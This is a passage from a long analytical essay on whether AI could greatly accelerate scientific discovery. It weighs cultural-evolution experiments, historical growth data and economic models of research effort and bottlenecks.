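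So understanding can replace much trial and error when someone has a theory that covers everything important and can calculate what follows from it. A theory that covers only some of what matters can lead people to stop looking in the right places, as happened in the Lille chains. A superintelligence would presumably notice sooner that its theory was incomplete, but to find out what was missing, it might still have to try something the theory gave it no reason to try.

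The wheel had only two important factors, so when a person understood one better and the other worse, the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Derex's team points out that such a balance is unlikely when there are many factors, since understanding one better would rarely make up for ignoring the rest. Developing a new drug or alloy is closer to the case with many factors.

### When a machine makes the discovery

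Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied what happens when a machine discovers something that people would almost never find. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked nodes, ten moves at a time, and each link won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely found this strategy because they dislike losses and tend to take the best immediate reward.

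The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the task by practice. Players in later generations saw how well five members of the previous generation had done, chose one to learn from, and recorded their own moves for the next generation.

In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy in every later generation, when there were no more machines to learn from, and the other six lost it. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people in mixed populations could explain the strategy in writing, so many of them had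 understood it as well as copied it.

The machines' advantage was a much shorter cycle time, not better reasoning. In the five minutes that people had to practise on six networks, the machines practised on 1,000. They could do this only because the whole task ran on a computer. Shorter cycle time also made the largest difference when we applied Henrich's formula to AI.

The strategy was also easy to pass on once someone had it, since it can be summed up as "take the losses first." In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, machines helped only when a strategy was hard for people to discover but not too hard for them to learn. The benefit disappeared if learners copied someone at random instead of someone successful. As a real case, they mention Go, where human players improved after studying the AI system AlphaGo. They contrast AlphaGo with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins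 extremely well but had not given biologists new intuitions of the same kind. Scientists can still use predictions they don't know how to make themselves. If most discoveries turn out like that, people will get the benefits, but further progress will depend increasingly on machines.

### Groups of AI agents

By 2026, researchers were also studying accumulation in populations of AI agents only. In *TerraLingua*, language-model agents live in a simulated world where they can die and can make artefacts that others find and extend. They produced long lines of improved artefacts, along with rules and institutions, but only when several conditions held together. The population had to survive, the agents could not have too much to keep track of, earlier artefacts had to remain available, and the agents had to balance being creative with staying alive. Adding agents, or making them more intelligent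 or more creative, was not enough by itself.

This fits the culture view quite well. It is also a reason to expect faster progress from AI, since engineers could adjust all of these conditions. A company could provide shared storage and keep its agents running far more easily than a government could reorganise a country's universities.

*GlossoGen* (2026) separates inventing from inheriting more clearly. Agents in this experiment developed new languages to communicate with each other. Only sufficiently strong models could construct a language, but weaker models could then learn some of these languages from them. The experimenters see this as evidence that current language models have the necessary ingredients for cumulative culture. However, the result shows only that an invented language can spread between models, not that it keeps improving as cumulative culture requires.

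In this experiment, only the more capable agents could invent a language, but agents that could not have invented one acquired it through social learning. If science works in a similar way, a few very capable systems could increase what a large number of less capable ones can do.

Choosing whom to learn from matters for machines too. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026) studies very simple networks that share their tentative solutions. Together they can overcome the failures of individual learning if they learn more effectively from the networks that have found the correct answer. It adds that in the real world, what is easiest to learn isn't always most useful. A population that spreads whatever its members learn fastest could therefore accumulate many ideas that are easy to learn but wrong.

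In the wheel experiments, each person inherited only two of the previous person's five settings. The Gothenburg team tried passing on the best two instead of the last two, but the chains had converged by the fourth generation. An AI could inherit all five, including the failures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Intelligence for Scientific Discovery* that AI systems for science should do this. Many programs that search for better molecules or algorithms keep their best candidates and discard the rest, although a failed trial may reveal a physical limit that would save the next search a lot of time. The paper is a review and doesn't measure how much time. Keeping failures still seems a plausible advantage, particularly over human scientists, who leave many of theirs unpublished.

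### From half an hour to a research career

Each person in the Gothenburg experiment made five attempts in 20 to 35 minutes and got an exact score for each. A scientist might wait years for a result and then argue with colleagues about what it means. Nearly all of these experiments removed that difficulty, so they probably make selective copying look easier than it is in research. Derex and Mesoudi note that when people aren't sure whether a new solution works, they may need to see several other people using it before they adopt it.

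The experimenters had also chosen the problem and knew what a good answer looked like. In the remedy game, they had decided in advance which ingredients existed and which mixtures would unlock them. Högberg and colleagues argue more bluntly that the wheel experiment couldn't test for invention because it left no room for it. Its participants chose between settings, and some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

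Short tasks may be poor tests of both views. They have to be simple enough for a volunteer to learn in minutes, so they leave out most of the inherited knowledge that is important on the culture view. The volunteers also have broadly similar ability, so the tasks can't show what a huge increase in intelligence would do. Language models remove the second limitation, because a researcher can give the same problem to a weak model and a strong one, each with and without the notes of a hundred predecessors. If the strong model without notes beat the weak model with notes on problems that take months, that would be much better evidence for the intelligence view than any experiment with wheels or puzzle boxes.

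## Historical accelerations in discovery

Experiments on cultural accumulation last minutes or hours, while the historical record covers thousands of years of real discovery. However, nobody controlled the conditions, and much of the evidence is poor.

Civilisation arose long after modern brains did, as Matthew Barnett pointed out, which seems to favour the culture view. Some researchers think those brains are only 40,000 years old, but *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that even on that estimate, people had them for tens of thousands of years while making little progress. Something other than better brains probably sped up progress, and the obvious candidates are the number of people and how they shared knowledge.

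### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of long-run progress on two assumptions. One is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions:

Ȧ/A = *gp*

Here *A* is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, *p* is the population and *g* is each person's research productivity.

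The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until income per person is back at the level that just keeps it steady. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less. If *s* is land's share of output, income per person is *A*/*p*ˢ, and keeping that constant means that population grows 1/*s* times as fast as technology. Kremer thought a third was a generous estimate of *s*, which would make population grow three times as fast. Putting the two assumptions together gives:

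ṗ/p = (*g*/*s*)*p*

In Kremer's model, the growth rate of the population is proportional to the population itself, so the doubling time halves with every doubling instead of staying the same as it does in exponential growth. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the whole infinite series fits into 2,000 years. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, can't continue to the end, so at some point the growth rate must stop rising with population.

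Kremer's figures show world population growth accelerating from about 0.0007 per cent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, 0.073 per cent until 1600 and about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Growth then slowed because people with higher incomes had fewer children. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the same break in the growth of the world economy, whose doubling time had been shrinking on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

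AI could restart the loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that the biological limits on population growth might matter less if machines can substitute for human labour. A company that spent its profits on more AI researchers would be like Kremer's farmers raising more children, except that it could add a researcher in minutes instead of twenty years. In Kremer's model, a thousand times as many people make technology grow a thousand times as fast, compared with 3.5 times in the earlier illustration of Henrich's formula.

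### The regions that the sea cut off

Kremer needed regions that had started with similar technology and then lost contact. This happened at the end of the last ice age, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. If population drives invention, the largest region should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when European voyages ended the separation.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
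|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer's ranking of the four inhabited regions by technology matches their ranking by land area. The probability of a chance match is 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, lowers the probability to 1 in 120.

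Kremer's model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World, the model correctly predicted that Australia and Tasmania would stay sparsely populated, but it gave the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. Comparing a handful of regions also can't separate the effect of population from the effects of everything else that comes with a large area. For example, the Old World had nearly all the big animals that people could domesticate. The evidence from Tasmania is in dispute.

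The Americas may be the most informative case. People there developed farming, cities and elaborate calendars without contact with Eurasia. The two populations had similar brains and developed many of the same things, but only thousands of years after both were mentally capable of it.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Most of Kremer's population figures for the last 12,000 years come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that the atlas's numbers for years before 1500 are mostly little more than guesses. For example, McEvedy and Jones acknowledge that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they still give population figures for that period. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400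 BC to a single speculative paragraph.

Guinnane also found that McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted a smooth exponential curve. Using such a number to test a theory about the shape of the curve is circular. Kremer had anticipated this and pointed out that exponential guesses would work against his theory that growth was faster than exponential. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias in his favour, but it doesn't make the figures more accurate.

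The error could easily be large enough to make a slowdown look like an acceleration, or the reverse. The atlas's figure of 170 million people in AD 1 implies that growth sped up from 0.037 per cent a year before that date to 0.061 per cent between then and 1500. Kremer's appendix also lists Colin Clark's estimate of 256 million for AD 14, which implies that growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. Archaeology can't yet show whether growth sped up in earlier periods either. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, argue that archaeological measures of population are too coarse to detect the growth rates of real hunter-gatherer groups.

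Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. In a reply below the essay, Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable. He thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, because growth has also accelerated since 1500, when the data are better.

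The researcher David Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, pointed out that growth can be faster than exponential even if the growth rate doesn't rise in exact proportion to output, as it does in Kremer's equation. When the growth rate is proportional to *y*ᴮ, where *y* is world output, any *B* above zero produces ever-shorter doubling times and, if nothing intervenes, infinite output at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling would take roughly 68 per cent as long as the one before. But he, too, thinks the data are so bad that we may learn little more from elaborate statistics than from informal argument.

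We therefore know that growth accelerated enormously, but not whether it did so smoothly or in jumps. Better brains may also have contributed to the prehistoric acceleration. Kremer allows that biological evolution may have contributed to early population growth, and Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, extends Kremer's model so that people's ability to innovate can evolve. The last few centuries are stronger evidence that growth can accelerate without better brains, since they spanned too few generations for much genetic change.

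### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thought the jumps were real. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled world output over two million years as a series of modes, each growing exponentially at its own rate. His preferred version had three:

| Mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
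| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because the modes overlap in this version. Industry had been spreading for centuries, but its contribution would not overtake farming's until about 2020. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another jump of similar size followed, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That forecast depends heavily on how Hanson combined the modes. When he simply added them together, the model fitted the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7), but it needed a fourth mode and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Two models that fit the same history about equally well can therefore give next doubling times as different as nine days and four years.

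Three modes also include only two transitions, and Roodman noted that Hanson was extrapolating from very few cases. By the same logic, Roodman added, the revolution after the next one might arrive within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. Growth since Hanson published has not fit the preferred version well. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and under that version the doubling time should have been falling towards 6.3 years. Yearly growth of 3 to 4 per cent, which Christiano considered normal in 2021, means a doubling every 18 to 23 years.

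In the final version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century. He also observed that a similar forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry. That observation is a good reply to someone who rejects rapid growth because it has no precedent, but it gives no reason to expect a particular rate or date.

### Printing, journals and organised research

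Output and population are indirect measures of discovery. Changes in how people shared and checked knowledge are more direct evidence, starting with the press that Johannes Gutenberg set up in Mainz around 1450. The price of books fell by two-thirds over the next 50 years, according to Dittmar (2011), *Information Technology and Economic Change*. By 1500, printers had set up presses in about 200 of the more than 1,000 historic cities Dittmar studied.

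Cities that had a printing press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to check. Few people outside Mainz knew the technique at first, and it spread as printers moved, so cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier. Those cities hadn't been growing faster beforehand. The estimated effect of printing remained large.

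Much of the benefit of printing seems to have come from practical skills. Printed arithmetic books taught future merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and port cities with presses gained the most. The benefits stayed local because books were heavy and easily damaged. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

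City growth is only distantly related to scientific discovery, and economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per person across whole economies. Knowledge of how to make a press also spread slowly. The earliest known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about 90 years after Gutenberg started. Until then, people generally had to learn from someone who already knew.

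Cheaper books let scholars compare what different authorities had written. The scientific revolution made it easier to find out who was right, through repeatable experiments and, from the 1660s, journals that published the results. According to counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, which Hanson cites, journals and scientific societies doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750, and journals then doubled about every 15 years. The world economy of 1750 took around a century to double, so science was growing several times faster than the economy long before most people were any richer. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which living standards barely rose, followed by a dramatic increase in less than two centuries.

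In the late nineteenth century, companies began to employ scientists in permanent laboratories, and research became an ordinary job for large numbers of people. Nobody has cleanly measured what this organisation added, because the number of researchers, their funding and their instruments increased too. Price's counts indicate the overall pace: "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, or 32-fold in a century. At that rate, discovery speeds up tenfold in about 66 years. The figure is rough because somebody had to decide which discoveries were important, but the pace of science may already have increased tenfold more than once.

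Research can also diverge when scientists share less of it. During the First World War, both sides kept most of their scientists and laboratories, but they received each other's journals more than a year late, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended.

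### Discoveries made more than once

Researchers were collecting cases of multiple invention long before Henrich and Muthukrishna used them as their main evidence for the culture view. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases. One example from Kevin Kelly's *Simultaneous Invention* is oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in Uppsala a year before Joseph Priestley did in Wiltshire. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) recounts Merton's remark that multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery, which people had described repeatedly since at least the early nineteenth century.

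In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley says surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. When only one inventor succeeded, the reason was often an accident or experimental mistake that nobody else was likely to repeat.

However, a list of twins can't show how common twins are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy collected studies that tried to count both:

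- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.
- In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, independent teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases.
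- The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions on competing claims to the same invention from 1998 to 2014. That is about 0.02 per cent of the patents involved.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. The calculation uses the same rate for every idea, but many people were looking for a telephone and few will look for the structure of an obscure protein. Important discoveries attract more searchers, so they are more likely to have a second discoverer. This probably explains most of the difference between Lemley's "almost all" and Clancy's 3 per cent.

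Even important ideas can remain unknown to researchers in other countries for decades. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Kolmogorov developed major results in probability from the 1930s and built a school of brilliant students in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians did much less in the fields where these two led than the size of the American profession would suggest. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

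This is good evidence that some individuals matter, though Kolmogorov's influence also depended on the school he founded. It is also evidence about what a superintelligence could do with existing knowledge. Clancy's low rates suggest that many ideas could already be found but haven't been. A better thinker would gain very little time if people always made discoveries as soon as the ingredients existed. At 2.5 per cent a year, finding an idea takes 40 years on average. A thousand times as much independent research effort would cut that to about two weeks, provided that finding the idea took only thought.

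### Social causes and large effects

The pace of discovery has risen many times over since 1450, as people printed books, founded journals, hired researchers and became more numerous. This did not require better brains, so proponents of the culture view can fairly cite it as support.

The historical record is much less useful to those who conclude from the cultural evolution view that AI will change science slowly. If shared knowledge drives progress, then past progress came from people finding faster ways to share knowledge, and history gives no sign that they have found the last one. AI systems would avoid many of the old delays, such as teaching each generation to read, but they would still need time to build instruments, wait for experiments and persuade people to use the results.

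Like the explorers' deaths and the laboratory experiments, history can't show that greater intelligence would achieve little, because it contains no case in which individual ability suddenly rose far above the human range.

Past accelerations also required many more people. By Price's counts, the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years while the number of important discoveries doubled every 20, so engineers quadrupled each time discoveries doubled. The comparison is crude, since most engineers don't do research, but economists using better data have found that research productivity has fallen since the 1930s. A large increase in research effort may therefore produce a much smaller increase in discovery, even when the researchers are machines.

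## Economic models of research effort and its limits

Economists have an equation for how discovery depends on the amount of research people do. They use it mainly to explain economic growth, but it also gives a rough idea of how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade, and whether AI could do that much.

### The research equation

Let *A* stand for the level of knowledge, which economists usually measure by productivity, and *S* for research effort. Then:

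Ȧ/A = *c* × *S*^λ / *A*^β

The left side is the growth rate of knowledge, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, since researchers working at the same time often chase the same results. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (unrelated to the β in Henrich's model) allows for ideas getting harder to find. When β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as knowledge increases. Kremer's assumption about invention is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

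If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to hold the rate of progress steady. That rate is steady when knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so 4 per cent annual growth in effort sustains 1.25 per cent annual growth in knowledge.

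Nobody has measured λ well. Duplication and growing difficulty look much the same in the historical record, because both reduce how much each researcher gets done. Economists who assume less duplication therefore have to attribute more of that reduction to growing difficulty. Setting λ to 1, which assumes no duplication, raises the estimate of β from 2.4 to 3.1.

### How much harder ideas are to find

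These estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. It measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found a similar pattern in farming, where crop yields rose fairly steadily while research on better seeds grew much faster. For the whole economy, *Ideas are getting harder to find*, a summary of the paper, reports that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. These figures imply that growth has dropped to a little over half its earlier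 rate.

"Research productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher, which may exaggerate the decline. A doubling today adds far more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1971 did. Productivity would have risen sharply if it were measured as transistors added per researcher.

Research difficulty has also grown at very different rates in different fields. Chip density doubled more than 20 times in the period studied, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. For the whole economy, with β at 3.1, each doubling of productivity multiplies the research effort needed to keep growing at the same rate by 8.6. A century's progress in a decade would therefore be much easier in a field that resembles chip design than in the average field.

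### Why researchers achieve less

One explanation is a side effect of cumulative culture. As knowledge builds up, each person can learn a smaller share of it, so researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on colleagues. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in 2009. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he suggests that AI's ability to bring together widely scattered knowledge may be an essential advantage. Noah Smith goes further on Noahpinion, arguing that AI removes the burden altogether because it can read the whole literature and reach the frontier of a field very quickly.

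Sparing a scientist her years of study would raise her lifetime output by only about 60 per cent, as we saw earlier. Combining many specialties in one mind could bring a larger gain, since a chemist and a statistician who work together each have to guess what the other knows.

The average researcher may also be less able than before. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, newcomers would be less able on average. They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research, for example, had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession were less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960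 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

This type of decline stops when the share of workers in research stops rising. Earlier forecasts treated the whole fall in research productivity as permanent. When Ekerdt and Wu separated out the part due to ability, standard models predicted 1.85 times as much long-run growth. But halving researchers' ability can account for only a factor of two, so most of the 41-fold decline must have other causes.

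Patents and test scores offer some support. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s with those who did so in the 1980s. After adjusting for the year, the newer inventors' early patents received roughly 43 per cent fewer citations. Young scientists and engineers also scored lower on an aptitude test than an earlier generation, while other workers did not. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain some of the patent result, because new inventors now have more to learn.

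Both problems would affect AI differently than they affect people. The millionth copy of a good AI researcher is as able as the first, which is a reason to expect λ to be closer to 1 for AI. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time, which would lower λ unless something coordinates their work.

Most recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenged the claim that ideas are getting harder to find at all. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* uses four decades of data on American firms. It found that the number of patents per unit of research spending was rising, and that firms that patented more still grew more productive at much the same rate as before. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents had fallen. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, suggests possible reasons,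 including slower growth in the supply of workers since the 1970s and the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest.

Patent counts are a poor measure of knowledge, because firms can split the same advance into more patents. But if Fort and colleagues are even partly right, economists who infer β from economic growth are attributing to research problems that arise elsewhere. AI could then speed up discovery more than the standard figures suggest, but the economy might benefit less from those discoveries than people expect.

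### A century in a decade

Suppose effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep progress steady. Over a hundred years, that multiplies effort by about 55 (*e*⁴ is 54.6). To fit the same progress into ten years, research has to meet two requirements:

1. Progress must run ten times as fast from the start, which takes 10^(1/λ) times the effort at once.
2. Knowledge then passes through a century's worth of growing difficulty, so effort must still rise 55-fold, but within the decade.

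| λ | Effort needed at once | Effort needed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 546 times |
| 0.75 | 21.5 times | about 1,200 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 5,460 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 620 for the middle row because they compound the faster growth in effort once a year, at 40 per cent, which gives only a 29-fold rise. Effort is also unlikely to jump 21.5-fold all at once. If it started at today's level and grew at a constant rate, it would have to reach about 2,700 times that level by the end of the decade, because the early years would contribute little.

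In the table, the extra effort comes from more researchers working in parallel. If the existing researchers and their experiments ran ten times faster instead, they would duplicate no more work than before, so the speedup would meet the first requirement whatever the value of λ. At a λ of 0.5, a tenfold increase in speed has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers. Shorter cycles also help more than larger populations in Henrich's model, though for a different reason.

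### How much effort could AI supply?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort from two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year. For example, the price of matching GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in under three years. The computing power available for running models is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability every year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year.

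MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case begins when AI systems can collectively match the world's human researchers. By then, a shortage of electrical power has stopped companies from increasing the computing power they use to train models, and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving itself. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running them doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce about three centuries' worth of progress. Even with λ at 0.5, the equation gives about two centuries.

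So the answer depends little on λ and far more on whether the equation still holds at such high levels of effort. Bloom and colleagues' estimates come from a period when effort rose 23-fold, and a ten-million-fold rise is far outside that range.

The weakest assumption is that machine thinking can replace every kind of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort included spending on laboratories and equipment as well as salaries, so the 23-fold rise in effort included many more instruments. AI would add far more thinking but, at first, hardly any equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much thinking as their equation implies. That helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing equipment, which is the point in dispute.

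In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable equation, in which AI does the work that is easiest to divide up first and eventually has to wait for experiments that must follow one another. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort:

Ȧ/A = *k* × ln *S*

The logarithmic equation is scaled so that a small increase in effort from today's level has the same effect as in the original equation with λ at 0.75. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, compared with about 178,000 times in the original equation before ideas get any harder to find. The two equations differ this much only for very large increases, and no country has ever tried anything like one of this size. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with the logarithm their case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

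### Bottlenecks and weak links

A simpler calculation shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Suppose AI can speed up four-fifths of the work in a project but not the remaining fifth. If it does its share ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the whole runs about 3.6 times as fast. At a hundred times faster, the whole runs 4.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could not make it run more than five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up of the whole project is possible only if AI can speed up more than nine-tenths of the work.

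Benjamin Jones's model also lets a laboratory move money between tasks. The laboratory divides its budget among tasks that are all necessary, and it spends about a third of the budget on machines and materials. If everything that machines now do became infinitely productive, the laboratory in his main example would progress 1.5 times as fast because those tasks would no longer take any time, and 1.5 times as fast again because it could spend the money saved on the remaining tasks. Together, the two gains would make progress 2.25 times as fast.

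| What becomes infinitely productive | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That and 25% of what people do | 4 times |
| That and 90% of what people do | 225 times |

By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about 53 per cent of what people do. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects far larger gains in mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in particle physics or drug development.

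The table may still be too optimistic for fields where research involves waiting. A lab with more money can hire more technicians or buy a second microscope, but it can't finish a study that follows patients for five years in one year. The limit from the simple calculation still applies to that part of research. The model also gives only the initial speed-up, before ideas get harder to find.

Charles Jones, a co-author of the Bloom paper, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. With Christopher Tonetti, he calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". A restaurant with infinitely fast waiters can still serve only as many meals as its kitchen cooks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy,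 output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. If AI did a third of all work infinitely well, output would rise by 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5. Output would more than triple with σ at 0.75 and become infinite with σ at 1.

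These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread, growth accelerates, but slowly at first. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

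The March 2026 draft notes that its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July the fastest case showed growth of 13 per cent in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner.

The model is less useful for predicting discovery because Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mixture of goods as the rest of the economy. Whatever holds back production in the model therefore also holds back ideas. Yet their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building, neither of which would delay a proof in number theory.

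### Getting round the slow steps

The main reply to these models is that people work to remove a bottleneck once it becomes expensive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks through one general stock of knowledge. In practice, companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up. AI researchers could do the same by extracting more from old data, replacing some experiments with simulations, or running many trials at once.

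Jones and Tonetti's history partly supports this reply. By their estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving. Most progress therefore came from removing weak links one after another. But this took 73 years, and the estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic".

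Past machines were also narrow. A combine harvester replaced people in the fields but was no use in the office, so each weak link needed its own invention. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. He argues that this is because a person still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. This is good evidence about ordinary computers but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which by definition would be better than people at making those decisions. The remaining weak links would be mostly physical or social.

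MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over fields, so slow fields can't hold it back. This is compatible with the weak-link models, which describe the steps within a single project. When we count discoveries, fast fields can make up for slow ones, since a hundred new theorems are still a hundred discoveries if medicine stands still. But a fast step in a project can't make up for a missing one, so designing a drug a thousand times faster doesn't make it usable before someone tests it. People who care about the total amount of new knowledge therefore have more reason to expect a century of progress in a decade than people who are waiting for a particular cure.

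### Where accumulated knowledge enters the equations

In the research equation, *A* appears only as an obstacle, but this conflicts less than it seems to with the culture view that accumulated knowledge is the main source of human power. A larger *A* still means that people can do more. The equation describes how fast *A* grows, and accumulated knowledge affects that growth in two opposite ways. It gives researchers better tools and ideas to build on, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries, and β measures only the net effect.

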